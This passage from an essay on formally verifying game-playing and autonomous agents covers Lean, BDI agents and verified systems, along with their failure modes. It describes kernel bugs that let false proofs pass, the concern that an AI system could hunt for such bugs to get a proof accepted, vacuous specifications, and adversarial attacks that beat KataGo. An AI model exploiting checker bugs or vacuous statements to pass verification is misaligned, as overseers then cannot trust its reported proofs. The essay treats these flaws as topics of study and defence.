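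| The code around the program passes moves on correctly | The network delivers a visitor's move twice, and the program subtracts it twice |
| The compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware work | A memory fault changes the stored size of the pile |
| The proof checker is sound | It accepted a proof of a false theorem, and the decision rule doesn't win |

How much must still be trusted depends on what the proof is about. If the proof is about rules on paper, the whole program must still be trusted, which is how Bratko's Prolog program could be wrong in some positions although its strategy was right. The company Antithesis, in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, describes the same gap in Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers still write the production code and bring their own assumptions to it. Ochagavía's theorems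 about noughts and crosses avoid this gap because they are about the program itself, though Lean's compiler and everything below it must still be trusted.

Automatic solvers must also be trusted, unless something else checks their answers, as Isabelle did for Z3 in the king-and-rook proof. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in another SMT solver that could have invalidated verifications relying on that solver.

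### The dispute over program verification

Some early advocates expected proofs to make testing unnecessary. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, a paper he had last presented in 1962, McCarthy (1985) wanted proofs to replace debugging and called it a "mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs.

The best-known attack on this programme is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by working with its proof, not because it has a formal derivation. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and they find most errors along the way. Program verifications don't go through this process, the paper argued, because they are long and shallow and nobody reads them.

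Their other objections concern the specification. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. Specifications of real software are also huge and keep changing. The payroll of the French railways, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. If programmers revise the specification whenever the program fails, and the program whenever it violates the specification, neither is an independent check on the other.

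De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but researchers have since verified a compiler and the core of an operating system. They also assumed that a person has to read a proof before anybody can trust it. With a small, reliable checker, nobody has to read every step of the Isabelle proof about the rook ending. People do still have to read the definitions and the theorem, and the objection about the informal step applies to these as much as it did in 1979.

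*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, gives the example of the American missile warning system that in 1960 mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack. A proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, because its designers had not thought of the moon. In a reply, Peter Ladkin summarises the general argument. Designers first model the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. Verification relates the program to the model but leaves open how the model relates to the world. Similarly, the proof about 21 counters gives no guarantee against an opponent who secretly removes a counter.

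Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that program verification is limited in principle. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it, but a program is a causal model of that structure, and its behavior when it runs depends on physical facts that no deduction can guarantee. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

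In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to papers by De Millo and colleagues and by Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) complained that neither paper had looked in detail at the work it criticised. But he did not dispute that verified programs can fail, and he listed as causes faulty machines, manuals, compilers and verifiers, and specifications that don't describe what the customer wanted. He mainly suggested separating two kinds of specification, which he named with terms from the philosophy of language. The *illocutionary* specification of a program that directs aircraft relates its inputs to its outputs. For example, the program must not clear a plane to land until the previous one has left the runway. Its *perlocutionary* specification is that the planes land safely. Whether the program meets the illocutionary specification is a purely mathematical question. Safe landings also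 depend on sensors, radios and pilots, so they can be proved only within a theory of how these behave. McCarthy therefore considered verification a branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as any other branch.

This answers Fetzer's conclusion better than Smith's. Engineers have no proof about steel, yet they calculate whether a bridge will stand, and nobody thinks the calculation worthless because it is conditional. But they have tested their theory of steel many times. If a theory leaves out the moon, proving more theorems within it doesn't help. The value of a conditional guarantee therefore depends on how often its conditions fail, which people can investigate by looking for bugs in verified systems.

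### Where verified systems fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data, and each came with a machine-checked proof. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it under unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

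| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | The server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the solver crashed, a build tool reported any program as verified |
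| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. All 11 occurred in Verdi and Chapar, whose proofs covered only safety, meaning that servers never give wrong answers. A server that has stopped responding still meets that condition. One crash happened in code generated from a verified function. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory reserved for nested calls. It would have returned the correct result, but the proof did not cover memory use.

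The second specification bug led to a disagreement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and did not understand the specified property to include recognising duplicates. The proof could not settle the disagreement, which was about what people could expect of the system.

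The absence of protocol bugs in the three prototypes is good evidence for verification, since these protocols are very hard to implement. One year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. In their explanation of the difference, a verified component can violate a proved property only if the program has a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it, while unverified code needs only one mistake. However, the 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. Most of the others were in storage and management tools, which were unverified or missing in the prototypes.

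Tests of other verified software found the same pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, reports that the CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end and that its verified optimisation passes had none.

In April 2026 kirancodes tested lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran it about 106 million times on unusual or damaged inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte compressed file could crash the archive reader, which no proof covered. The same kind of file exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

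One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't rule out a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

McCarthy thought that bugs in a verifier were unlikely to make it accept things it should reject. IronFleet's tools had bugs that did this, but they were outside the part that reasons about proofs. In July 2026 a more serious case occurred in Lean's kernel, the one component that every Lean proof relies on.

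On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from `False`, so the same method could have proved that a given agent always wins, or that it always loses.

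In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the bug to how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing all the ways to build an object. It can be nested, as when a node of a game tree contains a list of game trees. The kernel processes a nested type by generating an auxiliary type. Any parameter that the original definition never used disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel did not check it and missed the ill-formed expression placed there in the false proof. Lean's front end rejects such expressions, so exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

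Rechecking a proof with an independent program can guard against such bugs, although the false proof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that Lean skipped, but the version in use was a week old and had a different bug, which the expression was built to exploit.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several: an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's later release notes describe another bug that led both kernels to accept the same false proof. So a second kernel helps, but its mistakes are not fully independent of the first one's. Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Isabelle and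 the HOL systems construct recursive types and functions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so mistakes in these constructions can't produce a contradiction.

Another option is to verify the checker. McCarthy discussed the objection that this leads to an endless series of verifiers, and answered that a single widely used verifier would justify extensive human work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Lean began to include con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. Lean's original kernel checked this proof. The compiler and runtime must still be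 trusted, so the developers also translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's.

The runtime is a real concern. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that splits strings.

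Most of the kernel bugs described here required a maliciously constructed definition, so a person making honest mistakes in a chess proof would be unlikely to trigger them. The danger is greater if an AI system trying to get a proof accepted could search for such a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) gives this concern as one reason for building a verified kernel, although he had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

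### How to read "checked in Lean"

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before accepting such a claim, particularly if an AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms? A Lean file can declare anything as an axiom, including the theorem itself.
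4. Does a second kernel agree?

Computers can do most of the work for the last three, although it can be expensive. To compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author of the Xena post needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The first question requires somebody to read the statement. These two lines show why:

```
theorem agent_wins (n : Nat) (h : n % 4 < 0) : AgentWins n :=
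  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero (n % 4))
```

Here `n % 4` is the remainder when the pile n is divided by four. The intended theorem is that the agent, moving first, wins whenever this remainder is greater than zero, but the author typed `<` instead of `>`. No remainder is less than zero, so the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning that it applies to no pile, and the second line uses this fact to prove it. The proof needs no extra axioms, and any correct kernel would accept it whatever `AgentWins` means, even if the agent resigns on its first move.

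The assertion in Chapar's client program that could never fail was a mistake of this kind. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see the photo uploaded before it. But it checked only that the post was visible, inside a branch that ran only if the post was visible.

Two tests expose the faulty theorem about counters. The first is to try to prove that its premise holds in at least one intended case. With 21 counters, the remainder is 1, so the premise becomes 1 < 0, which is false. The second is to damage the agent on purpose and repeat the proof. If the agent now takes two counters from a pile of seven and the proof still succeeds, the theorem can't be the intended one. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates the second test by disabling random pieces of a program. On IronFleet, the tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average,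 depending on the function, to find the missing requirement about duplicates.

Reading the statement is harder if it depends on long definitions. In November 2026, the Xena Project post discussed a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones. The successful proof was itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable evidence for a theorem that gives an exact list, because a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence for a theorem that an agent wins, because some mistakes, such as forgetting one of the opponent's legal moves or adding a premise that is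 never true, make the theorem easier to prove.

Claims in prose can also be stronger than the formal statement. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project post. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. When Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on its pages were stronger than what the files proved.

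De Millo and colleagues' concern about independence applies again when an AI system writes both the agent and the specification, because the same misunderstanding can enter both and the proof will still succeed. The argument that Berzack and Katz's agent wins therefore depends on their review of the Connect Four rules, which a language model had written.

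## Agents programmed with beliefs and goals

In chess or the counter game, the agent sees the whole position, so its decision rules can refer to the position directly. A robot searching a collapsed building sees only what its sensors pick up, and some of that may be wrong. Its decision rules therefore have to refer to what it has recorded about its surroundings.

Many such programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Beliefs* are the program's stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or false. *Desires* are its long-term goals, and *intentions* are the goals it is currently pursuing. These words refer to parts of the program's memory and don't imply that it has a mind. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan, which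 Rao and Georgeff turned into a formal logic.

The rules of a BDI program have the form "if this is believed and that is wanted, do this". Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give an example rule for an agent with the goal of eating. If the agent believes it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop. Once there, it buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten.

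### A block-collecting agent

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced the BDI language GOAL in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. A goal in this language describes a state to reach rather than a task to carry out. They also gave a logic for proving properties of GOAL programs and proved one example correct. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen (2022) formalized this logic in Isabelle/HOL and used it to verify an agent that brings a block from a room to a drop zone.

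The agent starts in the drop zone with the goal *collect*. It believes that it is in the drop zone, and that it is not in the room, not next to a block and not holding one. It has five actions:

| Action | When the agent may choose it | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| go-room | It believes it is in the drop zone, and does not believe it is holding a block | It is in the room |
| go-block | It believes it is in the room, and does not believe it is next to a block or holding one | It is next to a block |
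| pick-up | It believes it is next to a block, and does not believe it is holding one | It is holding a block |
| go-dropzone | It believes it is in the room and holding a block | It is in the drop zone |
| put-down | It believes it is in the drop zone and holding a block | It has collected the block |

In the formal version, the agent's state consists of a list of beliefs and a list of goals, all of them formulas of propositional logic. The beliefs must not contradict each other. Each goal must be possible, and must not already follow from the beliefs. Two operators describe such a state:

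- B p is true if p follows from the beliefs.
- G p is true if p follows from one of the goals but not from the beliefs.

Once the agent believes it has collected the block, it therefore no longer has the goal of collecting it. The notation also distinguishes "does not believe that p", written ¬B p, from "believes that not p", written B ¬p. An agent that lacks information about p believes neither p nor ¬p.

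### From single actions to whole runs

Each row of the table becomes a statement like Hoare's P{Q}R, though Jensen puts the braces around the conditions. For go-room it is

{B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B holding} go-room {B in-room}.

Further axioms state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, going to the room must not make the agent believe that it is holding a block. These axioms serve the same purpose as the GDL rule that keeps old marks on the board in noughts and crosses. The axioms could contradict each other, in which case the theorem would be about an agent that cannot exist, so Jensen also proves that some way of updating the beliefs satisfies all of them.

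A run is an endless sequence of states. At each step a scheduler picks one of the five actions, and if the action's condition is false, nothing changes. Jensen assumes the scheduler is *fair*, meaning that at every point, each action will be picked again later. An unfair scheduler could pick put-down forever while the agent stood in the drop zone carrying nothing.

To prove that the agent gets from a condition p to a condition q, it is enough to prove two claims about single actions:

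1. If p is true and q is not, every action leads to a state in which p or q is true.
2. There is one action that always leads from such a state to q.

The first claim means that p stays true until q becomes true. Because the scheduler is fair, it eventually picks the action from the second claim, so q must become true then if it hasn't already.

In the first stage of the example, p is the condition that the agent believes it is in the drop zone, has the goal of collecting a block, and does not believe that it is next to a block or holding one. The condition q is the same except that the agent believes it is in the room instead of the drop zone. Going to the room leads from p to q, and the other four actions change nothing because the conditions for taking them are false. For go-block, this depends on the invariant that the agent never believes it is in both places at once.

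The Isabelle proof joins five such stages: the agent reaches the room, moves next to the block, picks it up, returns, and puts it down. Together they show that in every fair run, the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. The number of remaining stages works like a termination measure, except that it may stay the same for a while, so the proof gives no limit on how many steps a run takes.

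Jensen's general framework takes about 2,400 lines, and this one agent takes another 1,100, although it never has more than one useful action. Isabelle processes the example in about a minute. The framework covers only single agents, and its propositional logic needs a separate symbol for every room and block. Jensen also simplified the original GOAL program before verifying it. An earlier paper outlined how to translate GOAL code into the logic, but nobody has verified this translation in Isabelle, so it belongs to the trusted base.

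Jensen found no earlier work that used a proof assistant to verify agents, and such work is still rare. In *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) suggest this is partly because proof assistants can't directly analyse code in the languages engineers use. They wrote a small marketplace program in Soda, a language that compiles partly to Lean, and proved that changing an item in a list does not change the list's length. They found even this laborious, but the labour is probably less of an obstacle now that AI agents can write and verify whole Lean programs, as they did with lean-zip.

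### Choices and outcomes

Jensen's theorem concludes only that the agent believes *collect* (written B collect), which doesn't guarantee that *collect* is true. It also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, so the agent can't learn from a sensor that a door is locked. The theorem would still hold if the block slipped out of the robot's gripper on the way back and the agent wrongly believed that it had delivered the block.

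Fisher and colleagues allow sensors to change the agent's beliefs, but they too prove theorems about beliefs, and they argue that this is the right thing to do. In their view, one should verify what the agent chooses given its beliefs, and not what then happens in the world. The usual safety claim is that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with the claim that the agent never chooses anything it believes will lead to something bad:

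B(p ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I p,

where ◇ means "eventually" and I means "the agent intends".

Their practical reason is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Their other reason is that we judge people the same way. We say someone acted safely if they considered all the information they had and competently chose the option that seemed safest. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, but engineers can check this assumption if the pilot is a program.

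Fisher and colleagues turned three of the British Rules of the Air into claims about what an unmanned aircraft's agent believes. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. In the formal version, whenever the agent believes that something is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right. An aircraft with a jammed rudder could satisfy this claim while flying straight on, if its agent wrongly believed that it was turning right.

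### A platoon of vehicles

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to a line of vehicles in which a professional driver leads and the others follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells a vehicle in the line to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then agrees to the request. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand, after which the automatic speed controller takes over. Automatic steering starts when the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.

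A BDI program in the language Gwendolen makes these decisions in each vehicle. To verify it, Kamali and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program and tries every combination of perceptions and messages that the program might receive. They verified, among other things, that:

- a vehicle never starts to change lane to join unless it believes that the leader has agreed;
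- it never turns on automatic speed control unless it believes that it has changed lane;
- it never turns on automatic steering unless it believes that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead;
- it never turns off automatic control in order to leave unless it believes that the leader has agreed;
- if it asks to join and eventually receives the leader's agreement, it starts to change lane, unless it is already in the right one.

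The first four are safety properties and the last is a liveness property. The agent verification took around 12 hours, so checking a whole platoon this way was impractical. AJPF also can't handle timing. Kamali and colleagues therefore hand-built a simpler model of a leader and three other vehicles, and checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems. The check took less than three seconds and confirmed that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

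A pen-and-paper proof combines the two sets of results. It assumes that each belief property concerns only one vehicle and that the timing properties don't mention beliefs. It also requires the simulated environment in AJPF to allow every behaviour that is possible in the real one.

The verified program lacks two procedures that a real platoon would need. One keeps the platoon safe when messages arrive late, and the other dissolves it if the delays continue. AJPF could no longer verify any property once these procedures were added. This gap is serious because late messages are a common cause of a vehicle's false beliefs about the others.

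### When beliefs are false or missing

The theorems about the platoon rule out certain wrong decisions when the agent's beliefs are true, but false beliefs can still lead to wrong outcomes. If a faulty sensor measures 15 metres when the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, the joining vehicle will turn on automatic steering too early, even though the theorem about steering still holds.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, show what it takes to get from beliefs to facts. In their example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. They used AJPF to verify that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they had to add three assumptions:

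- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when both are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

With these assumptions, an automated prover completed the proof. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. The assumptions are explicit in the theorem, whereas they would tend to be harder to see in a detailed model of the world.

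Fisher and colleagues propose using formal verification for the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control system, and tests in real surroundings for the sensors and other hardware. The reliability of the agent's beliefs is then a separate question, which may require probabilities. If a robot overlooks a survivor buried under rubble, they do not call its decisions incorrect, because it did the best it could with the information it had.

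This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it helps identify which part of a system failed. But the comparison with people is weak because a pilot can distrust an instrument or notice a danger that nobody has mentioned, while a BDI agent can only have the kinds of beliefs its programmers provided for. If they forgot a danger, the outcome may be bad even if every belief is true and every choice follows the rules. Neither the proof about decisions nor a test of the existing beliefs would reveal the omission.

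Verifying an agent's decisions can find mistakes that testing misses. Dennis and colleagues checked a program for satellites flying in formation that had already gone through simulations and tests on physical equipment. They found situations it did not handle, such as a thruster reporting a new fault just after a successful repair, and added rules for them. Checking one property took 10 seconds when no thruster could fail, and checking another took 1 hour and 18 minutes when any of three could.

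### A robot that has to stop

In some recent work, the agent is a safeguard for software that nobody can verify. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) let ordinary navigation software steer a robot that inspects nuclear sites, and added a Gwendolen agent with a single rule. When an obstacle is within five centimetres, the agent gains the belief "too close". The rule then makes it send a stop command and add the belief "stopped". They used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

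This property is weaker than the original requirement, which was to stop immediately, because AJPF can't express deadlines. More importantly, the agent's own rule adds the belief "stopped". If someone deleted the stop command from the rule, the agent would still come to believe that it had stopped, and the property would still hold. The code that Benjumea and colleagues print for the simulated surroundings supplies the perception "stopped" at random, but never "too close". If the full code doesn't supply "too close" either, the property is vacuous.

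Benjumea and colleagues also base their case for the robot's safety on another proof and on physical tests. They used Dafny to prove that a model of the component that passes on driving commands replaces every command with zero speed after a request to stop. They also tested the complete robot in a laboratory by moving obstacles while it drove, and it stopped every time. These tests cover the step from the agent's decision to the robot's movement, which the AJPF proof leaves out. However, they point out that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may stop near a hazard. The agent has no belief about such hazards, so its single rule can't take them into account.

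Researchers still choose BDI agents because their decisions can be checked this way. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends them because AJPF checks the code that will actually run. It also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. Progress has been slower for agents built on large language models, which have no such list of rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had applied model checking to realistic long tasks, where a plan may contain hundreds of actions.

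## Learned players, which have no decision rules to write down

The strongest Go programs learn by playing against themselves instead of following rules that a person wrote. KataGo, a free program of this kind, contains a neural network, which is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo uses these outputs to guide a search before it moves.

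After training, the weights no longer change, so they define an exact decision rule, which is to play the move with the highest probability. One could write this rule, including the weights, as the axioms A. "G and A imply C" would then be a precise statement, but it would be hard to prove.

### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

The proof for king and rook against king relies on concepts such as the room and the critical square. White's rules use these concepts, so the lemmas can use them too, for example to state that the room shrinks within three moves. A network's weights don't define such concepts. Its calculations may contain something like the room, but somebody would have to find it among millions of intermediate values, define it, and prove that it behaves as expected in every position.

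Researchers are looking for such concepts. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) examines a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It gives three properties that hold after this move but not after the three alternatives that KataGo ranks highest. It uses 24 positions to measure how well such properties generalise in Go. That may be enough for an explanation, but a lemma must hold in every position it covers.

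The network may also fail to learn the concept a proof would need. Nim is related to the counter game but has several piles. Its winning rule is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained a program on Nim using a method similar to KataGo's, and found that changing the training settings did little to overcome the program's difficulty with this odd-or-even pattern.

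Backward analysis needs no concepts, but it has to go through every position, and Go has about 10¹⁷² of them.

The claim C is another obstacle. Whether a move loses depends on every possible reply, the network's answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game, so "the agent does not lose" is a statement about the network's outputs in every position that play can reach.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

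Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for opponents that beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. They trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to that network's weights.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the adversary was then ahead under the scoring rules in use. They then added a rule that allows KataGo to pass only when all its legal moves lie in territory it already holds securely. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

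They repeated the training against the improved KataGo and got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough:

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
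| none | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

A visit is one step of the tree search. KataGo used the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, while 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

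The adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's weakness resembles that of the faulty agent that takes two counters from a pile of seven, but it was much harder to find. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

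### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained for longer, along with two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would meet many versions of the attack. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program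 with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, network of December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, network of May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
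| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo never breaks this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, but it still misjudges what follows. A program can therefore obey every axiom in G and still overlook their consequences.

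The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row wins only 4% of its games when KataGo uses 4,096 visits, and FAR.AI's summary *Beyond the Board* reports that the attack in the first row wins 27% with 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and think that training on enough different attacks might work. But without a proof, the only way to find out whether KataGo has trained on enough attacks is to train another adversary and see whether it fails.

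The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced a stronger one in April 2026. The old win rates don't apply to it, and its greater strength in ordinary games is not evidence that the weakness has gone.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although players using the ring attack had done so years before. The match is weaker evidence of a flaw in KataGo than those attacks are, because Shin received a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game, which he won by 11.5 points with cautious play. A specification could reasonably require an agent never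 to lose from a winning position, but KataGo probably started these games from losing positions.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

If nobody can prove anything useful about the network, one option is to replace it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copy a network's behaviour into a decision tree, which chooses a move through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?". Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

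1. Let the current tree play, starting with the network itself in the first round.
2. Record which move the network would make in each position that occurs.
3. Draw a sample of all the positions recorded so far, favouring those where a bad move would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on this sample.

At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best in tests. The weight in step 3 is the position's value minus the value of the worst move. In the counter game, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a pile of seven has weight 2 because a wrong move turns a win into a loss. A pile of eight has weight 0 because every move loses against perfect play. The weighting therefore concentrates the tree's limited number of questions on positions where the choice of move affects the result.

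Bastani and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version of the video game Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom and the paddle isn't there. Five numbers describe a position: two for the ball's location, two for its velocity and one for the paddle.

The proof uses the invariant that whenever the ball is in the upper half, it returns there within 40 steps. That is enough time because the ball's vertical speed is at least one unit per step. If the paddle missed, the game would end and the ball could not return. The tree divides all positions into regions and makes the same move throughout each one, so within a region the next position is a linear function of the current one. A solver then searches for a ball that starts in the upper half and fails to return in time,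 and if there is none, the player never loses.

The solver found a counterexample. Bastani and colleagues removed it by making the paddle slightly longer, after which the proof succeeded. They had changed the game G instead of the agent A. That may be acceptable to an engineer who can change the equipment, but it isn't an option in a game with fixed rules, such as chess.

The theorem is a safety result about the tree, and this game has no win for the agent to eventually reach. The original network may still miss the ball. VIPER's learning method has no guarantee either. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a copy can be than the network, but the proof requires a kind of training that doesn't exist for decision trees.

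For Atari's original Pong, they had no description of the game's dynamics, so they could prove only robustness, meaning that small changes in the input don't change the tree's move. They also verified a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, using an approximation of the physics. All three trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

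Whether a small tree exists depends on which questions it can ask. In the game with 21 counters, suppose each question has to compare the pile with a fixed number. Neighbouring piles need different moves, so the tree needs a separate branch for each of the 16 piles the agent can face, and with 401 counters it needs 301 branches. If the tree can instead ask for the remainder after division by four, three branches are enough for any number of counters. Copying a network into a tree therefore doesn't remove the need for good concepts. Someone has to supply them, as Bastani and colleagues did when they described Pong by five numbers instead of by the pixels on the screen. (Some proposals for assuring far more complex AI systems also involve turning networks into programs that people can verify.)

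### Permitting only safe moves

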